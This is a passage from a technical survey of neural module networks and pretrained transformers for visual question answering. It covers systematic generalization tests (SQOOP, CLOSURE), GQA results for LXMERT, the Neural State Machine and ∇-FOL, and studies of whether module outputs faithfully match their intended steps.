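To check this, the team kept the modules fixed and trained the generator further on questions of both lengths, without giving it the correct programs. Accuracy on long questions rose to 77.8%, entirely because the programs improved, but was still 18 points below accuracy on short questions. The remaining errors could come from the generator or from modules that work less well in long chains, and the test does not separate the two.

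Mao and colleagues ran a related test that largely removes the generator from the comparison. They trained several systems on scenes with fewer than six objects and questions whose programs had a depth below five, but used a question parser already trained on all of CLEVR. On questions of any depth about equally small scenes, accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 92.1% for Johnson and colleagues' modules and from 98.8% to 94.5% for TbD-net. NS-CL, whose operations are written formulas, stayed at 98.9%. The drops in the two tests are not directly comparable in size, because the tests divide the questions differently and Mao and colleagues' deeper set still includes easy questions. But the modules evidently handled deeper programs far better than the generator produced longer ones.

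### SQOOP: one relation and two objects

Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, designed a simpler test in which they could control every part of the system. Their dataset, SQOOP, pairs images of five scattered letters and digits with questions such as "A left of B". With 36 characters and four relations, there are 5,040 possible questions. When the answer is no, the image still contains an A and a B, with another character to the right of the A and another to the left of the B, so a system that checks only half the question will wrongly answer yes.

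The team limited which pairs of characters appeared in training questions. In the hardest version, each character on the left of a question has only one partner on the right, which leaves 144 questions for training and 4,896 for testing. Easier versions allow 2, 4, 8 or 18 partners. Every version has a million training examples, so the systems train on many images even when the questions cover few combinations.

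The module networks in this study always use three modules, one for each character and one for the relation. The team compared two ways of connecting them:

```
tree:   left_of(A(image), B(image))
chain:  left_of(B(A(image)))
```

In the tree, the modules for A and B each work directly on the image, and the relation module combines their results. In the chain, each module works on the output of the one before it.

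With the tree, the network answered nearly all the new questions correctly, even in the hardest version. FiLM averaged 65.3% there and MAC 86.3%, where guessing gives 50%. Both scored above 99% when training included every pair, so they could do the task, but when trained on fewer pairs they did not learn a rule that applied to all of them. The Relation Network failed to learn the task in any version.

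MAC's accuracy differed between runs in a way that the average obscures. In 3 of 15 runs, it answered about 99.5% of questions correctly. In those runs, one of its cells had learned to concentrate on the first character in the question and another on the second, which is in effect the division of labor built into the tree.

Modules did not help without the right layout. In the hardest version, the chain scored barely above chance and worse than FiLM and MAC, although it uses the same modules as the tree and performed well when training included every pair. This is probably because the module for B is trained only on the output of the modules that come before it in the training pairs, so it doesn't learn to work after any others. Five training runs of the chain hardly agreed with one another on new questions, so its answers outside the training pairs were close to random. When Bahdanau and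 colleagues also gave every module in the chain direct access to the image, the chain performed about as well as the general-purpose networks.

### Can training find the tree?

The tree was the researchers' choice, so they next tested whether a network could find it. They gave the tree a probability *p* and the chain 1 − *p*, and computed the answer as

*P*(yes) = *p* *P*(yes | tree) + (1 − *p*) *P*(yes | chain).

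Training could adjust *p* along with the modules. The table shows results on the hardest version of SQOOP for two module designs: residual, adapted from Johnson and colleagues, and `find`, from the End-to-End Module Network.

| Module design | *p* at the start | *p* after training | Accuracy on new pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.08 | 68.1 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.56 | 98.4 |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.96 | 99.8 |
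| `find` | 0.1 | 0.00 | 52.5 |
| `find` | 0.5 | 0.94 | 99.2 |
| `find` | 0.9 | 1.00 | 99.6 |

Networks that started with a low probability of the tree never found it. This is unsurprising because the chain can also answer the training questions, so the training answers provide little signal favoring the tree. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that even a starting probability of 0.1 is generous, because this experiment has only two layouts, whereas the number of possible layouts for a realistic question grows exponentially.

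The second row looks odd because the network did well without settling on either layout. This may be because, under the formula, a 56% weight on the tree is enough for its answer to be chosen whenever the layouts disagree, if each layout puts all its probability on one answer.

In another experiment, the team fixed the tree but let each module learn which words of the question to use through soft attention, as in the End-to-End Module Network. In the hardest version, average accuracy on new pairs was 72.8%. With two partners per character, it rose to 97.2%, and nine out of ten runs were almost perfect, while only one out of ten MAC runs succeeded. A network that already had the right layout thus needed only a little more variety in the training questions to usually handle new pairs. But even in typical successful runs, the modules for the two characters also put weight on the relation word,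 as a `find` module in the End-to-End Module Network had done with the word "right".

### CLOSURE: familiar phrases in new places

SQOOP's questions have three words and a fixed form. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tested systems trained on CLEVR. CLEVR has phrases that locate an object by its position, such as "left of the ball", and phrases that match a property, such as "the same size as the ball". It uses the matching phrases in fewer places. For example, it never joins them to another phrase with "and" or "or", and never uses them in a question that compares two objects. CLOSURE's questions use matching phrases in the places where CLEVR leaves them out.

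The new dataset has 3,600 test questions in each of seven forms, all about ordinary CLEVR images. A person who can answer CLEVR questions would hardly notice the change. In the table, "position" and "match" stand for the two kinds of phrase, and the last three columns are for Johnson and colleagues' module network. The last of these gives its accuracy on the most similar CLEVR questions.

| Accuracy (%) | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA | Modules, own programs | Modules, correct programs | Modules, similar CLEVR questions |
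|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position inside match | 93.4 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 95.6 | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| Match inside position | 62.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 | 79.8 | 79.3 | 98.3 |
| Comparison with match | 66.2 | 65.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 | 90.7 | 99.2 |
| Comparison with match and position | 65.8 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 89.8 | 91.2 | 98.9 |
| Position "and" match | 41.4 | 63.7 | 33.3 | 37.6 | 64.9 | 99.0 |
| Object "or" match | 34.4 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 34.1 | 44.8 | 94.4 |
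| Position "or" match | 35.2 | 70.4 | 50.4 | 25.5 | 47.9 | 93.1 |

Only the first form was easy for every system. The "or" questions ask for a count, and the answers 1, 2 and 3 are equally frequent, so guessing among them would be right a third of the time. FiLM and the module network did no better than that. MAC, which doesn't use programs, did best on all three forms with "and" or "or". NS-VQA and the module network did better than MAC on the other difficult forms.

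Almost all of NS-VQA's errors on CLOSURE must come from wrong programs written by its generator, because its executor is written code and the system scored 100% on the similar CLEVR questions. The generator had trained on all 700,000 CLEVR questions with their programs, so a shortage of programs did not cause the errors. In CLEVR, a phrase joined by "and" always describes a position, and the generator may have learned to write `relate` for such phrases. The results also varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 18 to 28 points on the forms with "and" or "or".

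One can separate the module network's two sources of error. The drop from the last column to the one before it comes from the modules, and the further drop when the network uses its own programs comes from the generator. For "position 'and' match", the modules account for a drop of 34 points and the generator for another 27. For "object 'or' match", the drops are 50 and 11. The division is approximate because a wrong program sometimes leads to the right answer, but the modules account for the larger drop in six of the seven forms.

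This result damages both the original argument and the case for inspection. A person who checked the program for one of these "or" questions would find every step correct, but the answer would be wrong more often than right. The modules had learned to work in CLEVR's arrangements and behaved differently in new ones.

SQOOP had given the opposite result. Modules of the same basic design, arranged in a tree, handled new pairs almost perfectly. Bahdanau and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that SQOOP changes the words but never the layout, so the character modules always receive the image and the relation module always receives the output of two character modules. In CLOSURE, a module can receive its input from a kind of module that never preceded it in training.

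### Narrower connections between modules

CLOSURE suggests that the large feature maps passed between Johnson and colleagues' modules may make new combinations harder to handle, because a module can come to depend on details that are missing when a different module produces its input. The paper therefore introduces Vector-NMN, in which each module receives the image but outputs only the largest value of each channel over the whole grid. This list of numbers sets the scaling and shifting in the next module, as in FiLM.

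When given correct programs, Vector-NMN scored within about a point of its accuracy on similar CLEVR questions for six of the seven question forms. The exception was "position 'and' match", where it scored 86.3%, compared with 98.1% on the similar questions. When it used programs from its own generator, it scored only 32.5% on that form, and 64.9% and 47.4% on the two "or" forms. Better modules had removed most of the executor's errors but could not correct errors in the generated programs.

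Berlot-Attwell objects that the narrow output may not be the reason for the improvement, because Vector-NMN also shares weights between modules and gives each of them the image. Bahdanau and colleagues tested a version of the older modules with access to the image, and a version of the new ones that keeps the full grid. Both did worse than Vector-NMN on CLOSURE, which supports the narrow output as the explanation. However, the version with the full grid also did worse on ordinary CLEVR questions (94.8%, against 98.0% for Vector-NMN), so it may just be a weaker network. Berlot-Attwell suggests a comparison with TbD-net's attention masks, which would have been more useful for inspection. Vector-NMN's lists of numbers have no positions in the image, so a person can't view them as masks.

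### When the system must learn the program

Bahdanau and colleagues also trained some systems further on 36 questions from each of the seven new forms, mixed with the original CLEVR questions. When the new questions came with correct programs, NS-VQA reached 100% on every form. When it had to find the programs by REINFORCE, it still reached at least 99.5% on six forms, but only 51.2% on "position 'and' match", where Vector-NMN got 40.8%. The generator gave the right programs for this form such a low probability that they were never sampled and so never rewarded.

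MAC does not have to find a program, and backpropagation improved it on every form on which it had done poorly. It reached 93.0% on "position 'and' match", but only 80.7% and 83.3% on the two comparison forms, where the program-based systems were almost perfect. The program-based systems thus tended either to learn a new form completely or to miss it, while MAC often learned one only partly. Even these tests are fairly easy. Berlot-Attwell notes that no CLOSURE question contains more object descriptions than CLEVR questions do, so success on CLOSURE would not guarantee success on more complex questions.

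Systems with explicit structure therefore generalized well when they were given the right program and had modules suited to it, but much less well when they had to learn the program. This also makes the comparison with FiLM and MAC on SQOOP uneven. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021), which repeated that comparison, cautions that the two kinds of system are not directly comparable because the module networks received an optimal layout.

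Vani, Schwarzer and Lu (2021), in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, tried to make good layouts emerge with less supervision. They treated layouts as sentences in a language and borrowed a theory from cognitive science that languages become more regular as each generation learns them from the last. Their method still needed some correct programs to start from, but it was better at recovering correct programs from limited supervision, and could outperform the same kind of network trained without it on CLOSURE and on a new split of SHAPES.

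## 2019–2021: real photographs and pretrained transformers

Module networks never led by much on photographs. On the first VQA dataset, the End-to-End Module Network scored 64.9% in 2017, and an attention model with the same image features scored 64.7%. People wrote that dataset's questions, and many do not translate into a program. Berlot-Attwell notes that the first module network's parser introduced spurious terms into roughly 10 to 20% of the questions. For example, it turned "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" into `be(people, likely)`, which no sequence of masks could answer.

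GQA removed this difficulty in 2019 by pairing photographs with generated questions that have programs. But photographs contain far more kinds of things than CLEVR's three shapes, eight colors and four spatial relations. One vocabulary drawn from GQA's scene graphs has 785 kinds of object, 303 attributes and 170 relations. In *Meta Module Network for Compositional Visual Reasoning*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2019) tested NS-VQA, which runs code on a table of detected objects, on GQA. NS-VQA scores 99.8% on CLEVR, but it scored about 30% on GQA, below the 41% that a network gets from the question alone. They attribute the low score to the tables, which have to be accurate for the code to work.

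### LXMERT

The new competitors were transformers, networks that use attention to repeatedly update each item, such as a word, with information from other items. Tan and Bansal (2019) built *LXMERT*, one of the first transformers to process images and sentences together.

An object detector, which stays fixed, picks out 36 regions in each photograph. LXMERT represents each region by 2,048 numbers from the detector and the coordinates of its box. The words first pass through nine layers in which they attend only to one another, and the regions pass through five such layers of their own. Five cross-modality layers then connect the two. If *x* is the vector for a word and *y*ⱼ the vector for region *j*, the word receives

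Σ αⱼ*y*ⱼ, with αⱼ = softmaxⱼ(score(*x*, *y*ⱼ)),

where the score measures how well the two vectors match. Each region gathers information from the words in the same way. A special marker in front of the sentence takes part in all of this, and a classifier turns its final vector into the answer. LXMERT has no program, and nothing in its design assigns a task to any layer.

Before training on a particular dataset, Tan and Bansal pretrained the whole network on five tasks:

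- predicting hidden words, such as "carrot" in a sentence about someone eating one, where the picture settles what the words leave open
- predicting the detector's features for hidden regions
- predicting the detector's labels for hidden regions
- deciding whether a sentence belongs to an image, after swapping half of the sentences for wrong ones
- answering the question, when the sentence is a question

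The pretraining data contain 9.18 million pairs of images and sentences but only 180,000 different images. About two thirds of the sentences are captions. The rest are questions, including those in the training and development sets of VQA v2 and GQA. Pretraining took ten days on four GPUs. Four passes through a dataset were then enough to adapt the network to it.

| Accuracy on development questions (%) | VQA v2 | GQA | NLVR2 |
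|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT without pretraining | 65.1 | 50.0 | 50.9 |
| With weights from BERT, pretrained on text alone | 65.5 | 56.2 | 50.9 |
| With the five pretraining tasks | 69.9 | 60.0 | 74.9 |

The transformer design alone did not produce good results. Without pretraining, LXMERT did worse than MAC on GQA and no better than guessing on NLVR2, which asks whether a sentence about a pair of photographs is true or false. According to Tan and Bansal, the End-to-End Module Network and FiLM had also failed on NLVR2. Pretraining raised LXMERT's accuracy on NLVR2 by 24 points. None of NLVR2's images or sentences were in the pretraining data, so this gain came from what LXMERT had learned on other datasets. On the official test sets, LXMERT raised the best published score from 53.5% to 76.2% on NLVR2, from 57.1% to 60.3% on GQA and from 70.4% to 72.5% on VQA v2.

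### The Neural State Machine

Hudson and Manning, who also designed GQA and MAC, took a more structured approach in *Learning by Abstraction* (2019). They introduced the Neural State Machine, which answers a question by moving attention around a graph of detected objects.

The graph keeps the detector's doubts. For each object and each property, such as color, the detector gives every possible value a probability *P*(*k*). The machine represents the property as

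*s* = Σ *P*(*k*)*c*ₖ,

where *c*ₖ is a learned vector for the word *k*. An object that is probably red but possibly orange gets a color vector between the two, whereas NS-VQA would simply record "red". The machine represents relations between nearby objects in the same way.

A recurrent network turns the question into a series of instructions, each a weighted average of the question's words. At each step, the machine computes how well every object's own properties fit the instruction, and how well the relations leading to it from the currently selected objects fit. These give two sets of weights over the objects, *p*_prop and *p*_rel, each of which adds up to one. The new attention is

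*p* = *r* *p*_rel + (1 − *r*) *p*_prop,

where *r* is the degree to which the instruction is about a relation.

In the running example, suppose attention is on the large metal sphere and the instruction mixes "right" and "cube" equally, so *r* is 0.5. With invented weights, the step looks like this.

| Object | *p*_rel ("right") | *p*_prop ("cube") | New attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow cube | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
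| gray sphere | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| green sphere | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| blue cube | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The blue cube receives the most attention, but half of the attention stays on two objects that a symbolic program would have dropped. Spreading attention this way helps when the detector's output is uncertain, and it allows backpropagation to train the machine from answers without any programs.

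It also makes the steps harder to read. Berlot-Attwell points out that the instructions are vectors, and a person can only guess what each one means from the words it draws on. The final classifier also receives an encoding of the whole question, as in the 2016 module networks, so the answer need not depend on the attention. The graph connects only objects that are close together, so in Berlot-Attwell's example of a ball game, the machine cannot relate a thrower to a catcher across the field.

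The structure did improve accuracy. On GQA's development questions, the full machine scored 62.95%. It scored 55.41% when it answered from the graph without moving through it, 58.83% without relation types, and 58.48% with ordinary image features in place of the word-based properties. Hudson and Manning also trained the machine without questions about food or animals, then tested it on such questions. It scored 40.24%, compared with 31.12% for MAC, although the machine's detector had learned to recognize food and animals.

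### The Meta Module Network

Chen and colleagues kept explicit programs but replaced the separate modules with a single network. GQA needs 48 functions, compared with 25 in their version of CLEVR, and a conventional module network needs new weights for each. Their Meta Module Network instead gives one shared module a recipe, such as "function: relate; geometric: to the left", which it encodes as a vector. The module uses this vector to attend first to the outputs of earlier steps and then to the image regions.

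This allows the network to attempt functions it was not trained on. Chen and colleagues removed all training questions that use `verify_shape`, which checks an object's shape. The network could still draw on related functions such as `verify_size` and `filter_shape`, and it scored 61% on `verify_shape`, compared with 74% after full training and 50% for guessing. On `relate_name`, it scored 23% without training on that function and 49% with it.

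Training also used correct intermediate results. A symbolic program ran on the human-made scene graph and recorded which object each step should select, and each step of the network learned to predict that object. This raised accuracy on GQA's development questions from 58.1% to 60.4%.

The resulting display looks like a module network's, with a program and a highlighted object for each step, but it is a weaker guide to the computation. Each step passes on a list of 512 numbers. A small side network uses this list to choose which object to display, and later steps never receive that choice. The whole question also influences the image features before the program starts, so any step can respond to words that belong to another step. Chen and colleagues call their design "inherently a monolithic network".

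They measured how often the displayed object was right. The network's first choice matched the symbolic program's in 59% of steps, compared with 2% for random choice. The match rate was 44% for `relate` and 67% for `filter`. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the symbolic program recorded only the first object when several were correct. Even so, the displayed object is often wrong.

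### A structured model in the lead

Chen and colleagues list scores for all these systems on the same GQA test questions. Their table also includes MCAN, an attention network designed for photographs, and a conventional module network.

| GQA accuracy (%) | Extra training material | Yes/no | Open | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | none | 71.23 | 38.91 | 54.06 |
| Module network | programs | 72.88 | 40.53 | 55.70 |
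| MCAN | none | 75.87 | 42.15 | 57.96 |
| LXMERT | pretraining | 77.16 | 45.47 | 60.33 |
| Meta Module Network | programs and scene graphs | 78.90 | 44.89 | 60.83 |
| Neural State Machine | scene graphs | 78.94 | 49.25 | 63.17 |

Structured models remained competitive with pretrained transformers at first. In 2019 the Neural State Machine had the highest score of any published single model, almost three points above LXMERT, and the Meta Module Network also scored slightly higher than LXMERT. Among GQA challenge entries that combined several copies of a model, the Neural State Machine came third with 67.25%, while LXMERT scored 62.71%. The winning entry scored 73.33% and used GQA's programs in training.

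The conventional module network, the closest to the systems of 2016 and 2017, fell behind. The two structured systems that did well lacked much of what made those earlier systems readable. They also relied on GQA's human-made scene graphs, which other datasets rarely have. LXMERT used neither the graphs nor the programs, though its detector was trained on Visual Genome, the collection of labeled photographs that GQA's graphs come from.

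### How much of the error came from perception

Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, separated errors of perception from errors of reasoning. Their system, ∇-FOL, translates each GQA program into first-order logic, the formal language of "there is" and "for all", and evaluates it with probabilities. A network estimates the probability that each object is, say, a chair, and fixed formulas do the rest. `Filter` multiplies probabilities. If *a*ᵢ is the probability that object *i* fits the description, the probability that at least one object fits is

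1 − Π(1 − *a*ᵢ).

For four objects with probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.95, this gives 0.96. The formulas have no learned parameters, so the system's accuracy depends entirely on the program and the input probabilities.

| Programs | Information about the image | GQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| correct | human-made scene graph | 96 |
| correct | features from a detector | 51.86 |
| predicted | features from a detector | 51.45 |

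Accuracy fell by about 44 points when a detector's features replaced human labels, but by less than half a point when predicted programs replaced correct ones. Perception was therefore by far the larger problem, although the size of the gap is only a rough estimate. The 96% accuracy with human labels was measured on a different set of questions. It also overstates how well the logic works, because GQA's questions were generated from those same scene graphs, which therefore contain nearly everything needed to answer them. People, who have only the photographs, score 89.3%. Some of the 44 points may also reflect poor training rather than information missing from the features, because the network that estimates the probabilities learned only from final answers.

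Amizadeh and colleagues then called a question easy if the logic answered it correctly from the detector's features and the correct program, and hard otherwise.

| Accuracy (%) | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∇-FOL with predicted programs | 51.45 | 97.61 | 1.81 |
| ∇-FOL with calibration | 54.76 | 93.68 | 12.91 |
| MAC | 55.37 | 76.30 | 30.54 |
| LXMERT | 61.07 | 82.13 | 38.43 |

LXMERT's lead over the logic came entirely from the hard questions. Its correct answers to those questions added about 18 points to its overall accuracy, and its mistakes on easy questions lowered it by about 9. The logic may have answered some of the easy questions correctly by chance, since the published scores imply that about 41% of the test questions were yes/no, and a guess on those is right half the time.

 

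If the visual features do not show that a chair is broken, the logic fails on the question "What is behind the broken wooden chair?" A system can still answer by ignoring "broken" when the photograph has only one chair. Amizadeh and colleagues count this as reasoning, and people do it too. However, letting a system ignore parts of a question also lets it fall back on the usual answer.

Their calibration step shows the trade-off. A recurrent network processes the terms in the program and adjusts the probability α at each step to

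*c*α^*a* / (*c*α^*a* + *d*(1 − *c*)(1 − α)^*b*),

where it chooses *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. With *a*, *b* and *d* at 1 and *c* at 0.9, a doubtful 0.3 becomes 0.79, but 0.01 rises only to 0.08, so the network can strengthen weak evidence but can hardly invent it. Calibration raised overall accuracy by 3.3 points, all of it on yes/no questions. It also more than doubled the errors on easy questions, from 2.39% to 6.32%.

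### Why pretrained models took over

The survey *Vision-Language Pre-training* (2022) reported that research on neural module networks "becomes less popular". The GQA results help distinguish among the possible reasons.

Every training question in GQA comes with a program, and Chen and colleagues' generator produced programs that gave the correct result 98.8% of the time when run on the true scene graph. The conventional module network had programs to learn from and still scored below MCAN, which had none, so a shortage of programs cannot explain its lower score on GQA. The shortage mattered more on VQA v2 and NLVR2, which have no programs.

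Similarly, a fixed list of operations was enough for most GQA questions. Amizadeh and colleagues covered 98% of them with four basic operations. Such a list is less likely to cover questions that people write freely, like the one about the work day.

Training was slow because each question needed a different network, so Johnson and colleagues had to run each program in a batch separately. With only one example at a time, batch normalization kept their modules from converging. The slowness was an implementation problem, which the Meta Module Network avoids by running as a transformer with some connections masked out. Pretraining LXMERT also required far more computation than training the Neural State Machine, which took about 30 hours on one processor once its graphs were ready.

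Detector errors did more damage. They hurt programs most, because a step that selects the wrong object passes it to every later step. Transformers can often make up for a missing object with other evidence or a good guess, but detector errors hurt them too. In *VisQA*, Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of LXMERT the human-labeled objects instead of detected ones, and its accuracy on questions with rare answers rose from about 20% to about 80%.

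Perception was the main obstacle, so systems gained more from better recognition than from better handling of reasoning steps. The steps still helped, since the Neural State Machine scored 7.5 points lower without them.

The best-supported cause is the reuse of pretraining, which added 10 points to LXMERT's accuracy on GQA and 24 on NLVR2. Scene graphs and programs could make up for a lack of pretraining only on GQA. Tan and Bansal could adapt one pretrained network to three datasets with small changes, whereas a module network needed a new set of operations and a source of programs for each dataset. Pretraining and modules can be combined, and researchers built a module network on LXMERT in 2020. None of the comparisons above used the same pretraining for both kinds of system, so they cannot show how much the modules themselves lowered accuracy.

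### What analysts could recover from attention heads

Inspecting LXMERT means reading attention maps rather than a program with named steps. These maps are grids that show how much each word or image region draws on every other. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head produces its own map. Even the small version that Jaunet and colleagues studied has 136 heads.

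The VisQA tool displays all the attention heads at once and colors them by how narrowly their attention is focused. Analysts can open an attention map, find the heads that connect a given word to a given region, and switch heads off by spreading their attention evenly.

In one case, the model was asked whether a knife was in the top part of a photo. The knife was at the bottom, but the model answered "yes" with over 95% confidence. The detector had missed the knife, and no head connected the word "knife" to a suitable region, though one linked it mostly to fruit. A version trained first on human-labeled objects and then on detected ones linked "knife" to two regions labeled as handles and answered correctly.

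In another case, this improved model answered "yes" to "Are there both knives and pizzas in this image?", although there was no knife. It answered "no" when the two nouns were swapped, so it seemed to ignore the first. The analysts found that "and" received little attention, while 19 heads focused sharply on "both". Switching off those heads corrected the answer. It also raised accuracy on the 34 evaluation questions containing "and" from 62% to 76%, or by about five questions. This is stronger evidence than an attention map alone, because it shows that the heads affected the answers, but it does not show how the model combines two conditions. In TbD-net, a module called And combines them using a formula that anyone can check.

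Jaunet and colleagues also asked six experts in deep learning to use VisQA on six examples, with the model's answers hidden. The experts predicted whether the model would be right with about 75% accuracy and named its exact answer 61% of the time. They also judged whether it was reasoning or exploiting a bias in the training data, with a precision of 75%. If each expert judged every example, these figures come from only 36 judgments, which leaves a margin of error of about 14 points on the 75%. The study had no comparison group that saw only the question and image. Its standard for "bias" was also indirect, based on how rare the right answer was.

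The experts' sessions lasted two hours on average, including training, and two of the six felt overwhelmed at first. Larger models have more heads than fit comfortably on a screen. VisQA also depends on a detector that divides the image into a few dozen labeled regions, and Jaunet and colleagues note that VisQA does not work for transformers that take pixels directly.

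## 2020 onwards: measuring whether modules do what their names say

Before 2020, researchers mostly judged the steps of module networks on photographs by looking at a few examples. Hu and colleagues had asked people how clear the steps were, and Mascharka and colleagues had scored attention masks, but only in CLEVR's simple scenes. In 2020, Subramanian and colleagues marked the correct output of each step for several hundred sentences about photographs, then compared a trained network's outputs with these marks. They call the degree of agreement module-wise faithfulness.

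### A network with the right programs

The network predicts whether a sentence from NLVR2 is true or false of a pair of photographs. Subramanian and colleagues built it on LXMERT, a pretrained transformer, so its modules work on LXMERT's vectors for words and detected boxes.

Each module that selects objects outputs a probability for every box. `find[dogs]` should give high probabilities to boxes around dogs, and `filter[black]` should keep them high only for the black ones. `with-relation` should keep objects that stand in some relation to others, and `relocate` should move from one thing to a related one, such as from a dog to its tongue. The steps that compare counts or join conditions are fixed formulas. For example, the probability that two counts *a* and *b* are equal is

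Σₖ *P*(*a* = *k*) *P*(*b* = *k*),

where *k* runs from 0 to 72.

Crowdworkers had already broken NLVR2 sentences into steps for a dataset called Break, and the team automatically converted these steps into programs, producing 26,311 examples for training and 5,772 for evaluation. Each program also specifies which words belong to which module. The network used these gold programs, which are assumed to be correct, in both training and testing instead of writing its own, so errors in its steps could not come from a faulty program generator. Some of the programs are needlessly complicated, such as one that finds the brown dog twice for a sentence about a brown dog with its tongue out. Apart from the programs, the basic network learned only from whether each sentence was true or false.

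### Matching boxes

Experts drew the correct boxes for every `find`, `filter`, `with-relation` and `relocate` step in 536 evaluation examples. A detector's box is rarely identical to a hand-drawn one, so two boxes count as matching if the area they share is more than half the total area they cover. A box counts as selected if the module gives it a probability above 0.5. Precision is the share of selected boxes that match a hand-drawn box, and recall is the share of hand-drawn boxes that match a selected one.

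Suppose an image has two dogs, and `find[dogs]` selects two overlapping boxes around the first dog and one around a bench. Two of the three selected boxes are right, so precision is 0.67. Only one of the two dogs has been found, so recall is 0.5. The F1 score combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.57 here. The team calculated F1 for each example and averaged the results.

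### "All the dogs are black"

One of the team's examples is the sentence "All the dogs are black", about an image with two dogs, only one of which is black. The program is

```
equal(count(find[dogs]),
      count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

The basic network correctly answered "false", but its `find[dogs]` step missed one of the dogs. Subramanian and colleagues explain that `find` was also doing the filtering meant for `filter`. The table shows the effect this fault would have if every other step worked perfectly.

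| Step | Intended result | If `find` selects only black dogs |
|---|---|---|
| `find[dogs]` | both dogs | the black dog |
| `count` | 2 | 1 |
| `filter[black]` | the black dog | the black dog |
| `count` | 1 | 1 |
| `equal` | false | true |

This fault alone would have made the answer wrong, so something later in the network must have compensated for it. The output of `filter` was also faulty, and a counter that receives image features can produce a number that does not match the selected boxes. Someone who saw only the program and the answer would have had no reason to suspect any of this.

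In many other programs, the merged step doesn't change the answer. For a sentence about how many black dogs there are, `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))` gives the same number whether `find` selects every dog or only the black ones. Training on answers therefore does little to discourage the merging.

### Higher accuracy with worse steps

The team tried three kinds of counter and two other changes. The table shows accuracy on NLVR2, the overall F1 score, and the F1 score for each type of module.

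| Version | Accuracy (%) | Overall F1 | `find` | `filter` | `with-relation` | `relocate` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT without modules | 71.7 | | | | | |
| Flexible counter | 71.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Summing counter | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Graph counter | 69.6 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Graph counter, hidden words | 67.3 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
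| Graph counter, pretraining | 69.6 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Graph counter, both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Upper bound | | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The upper bound is the score of a network that always selects the right boxes from those the detector proposes. It is below 1 because the detector misses some objects.

The most accurate module network had by far the lowest overall F1, 0.11, which also suggests faults much worse than merging two steps. If `find` selected only black dogs in the example above and everything else worked, the network would match three of the five hand-drawn boxes and select no wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.75. When the team pooled all the examples instead of averaging their scores, only 7% of the boxes the flexible version selected were right.

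The best combination raised F1 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The F1 gain is large, but the score is only about half the maximum possible with the detector's boxes. The exact figures depend on the averaging method. Under three alternative methods, the best combination scored between 0.38 and 0.62 and the flexible version between 0.11 and 0.39, and the best combination scored higher each time.

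Scores were also lower for rare and small objects. `find` averaged 0.71 for dogs, which are common in NLVR2, but 0.05 for safety pins. The objects that `relocate` should select covered 7% of the image on average, compared with 19% for `find`. Some of the `relocate` objects, such as spots or tongues, are also hard to mark with a box. A low score for `relocate` may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of drawing and matching the boxes.

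### How the remedies work

The flexible counter multiplies each box's features by its probability, adds up the results and passes the sum through two small networks that output a number. Because it receives image features, it can learn to recognize black dogs by itself, and training then does little to improve the modules before it. In one published example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet the counter correctly output three.

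The summing counter adds up the probabilities. If the total is too high, training pushes the probabilities down directly, which adjusts the modules that produced them. But it counts an object twice if two selected boxes overlap on it, and twenty boxes with a probability of 0.05 each add up to one object. The graph counter fixes both problems with fewer than 300 learned parameters and no image features as input. It uses the overlap between boxes to group those that probably show the same object, and it learns to ignore boxes with low probabilities.

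For the pretraining, the team used GQA questions that need only `find` and `filter`, such as "Are there any red cars?" People had already labeled the objects in GQA's photographs, so the team could train the two modules on the correct boxes as well as the correct answers. This raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.36 without lowering accuracy, and it required no such labels for NLVR2.

The last change gives LXMERT only the words that the program assigned to the module. When LXMERT processes the full sentence, it mixes information between words, so its representation of "llamas" can also reflect the word "eating" elsewhere in the sentence. In one image, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas, presumably because it was searching for llamas that were eating. After the change, the module selected the right boxes. Without pretraining, however, the change lowered accuracy by more than two points, so the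 removed words had also been useful.

According to Berlot-Attwell, restricting the modules or labeling their outputs makes a network's steps easier to trace, but restricted modules have less capacity to learn new things, and labeling takes work.

### The same test on text

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment with a module network that answers questions about passages from DROP, a dataset whose questions often involve sorting, comparing or adding numbers. For 215 questions, they marked the words each module should select. Here the faithfulness score measures how far a module's output is from the marked words, so lower is better.

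Training `find-num` and `find-date`, the modules that pick out numbers and dates, on automatically generated labels improved the faithfulness score from 11.2 to 6.5. The answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Removing the modules for sorting and comparing worsened the faithfulness score to 8.4, because other modules had to take over those steps. For a question about the longest touchdown, for instance, `find[touchdown]` then has to pick out the longest one by itself.

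The team also tested a module called `extract-answer`, which takes the answer from the passage without intermediate steps. In a network trained without programs, removing this module improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. The flexible counter, another powerful module, also improved the answers while making the steps less faithful.

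### Did better modules generalize better?

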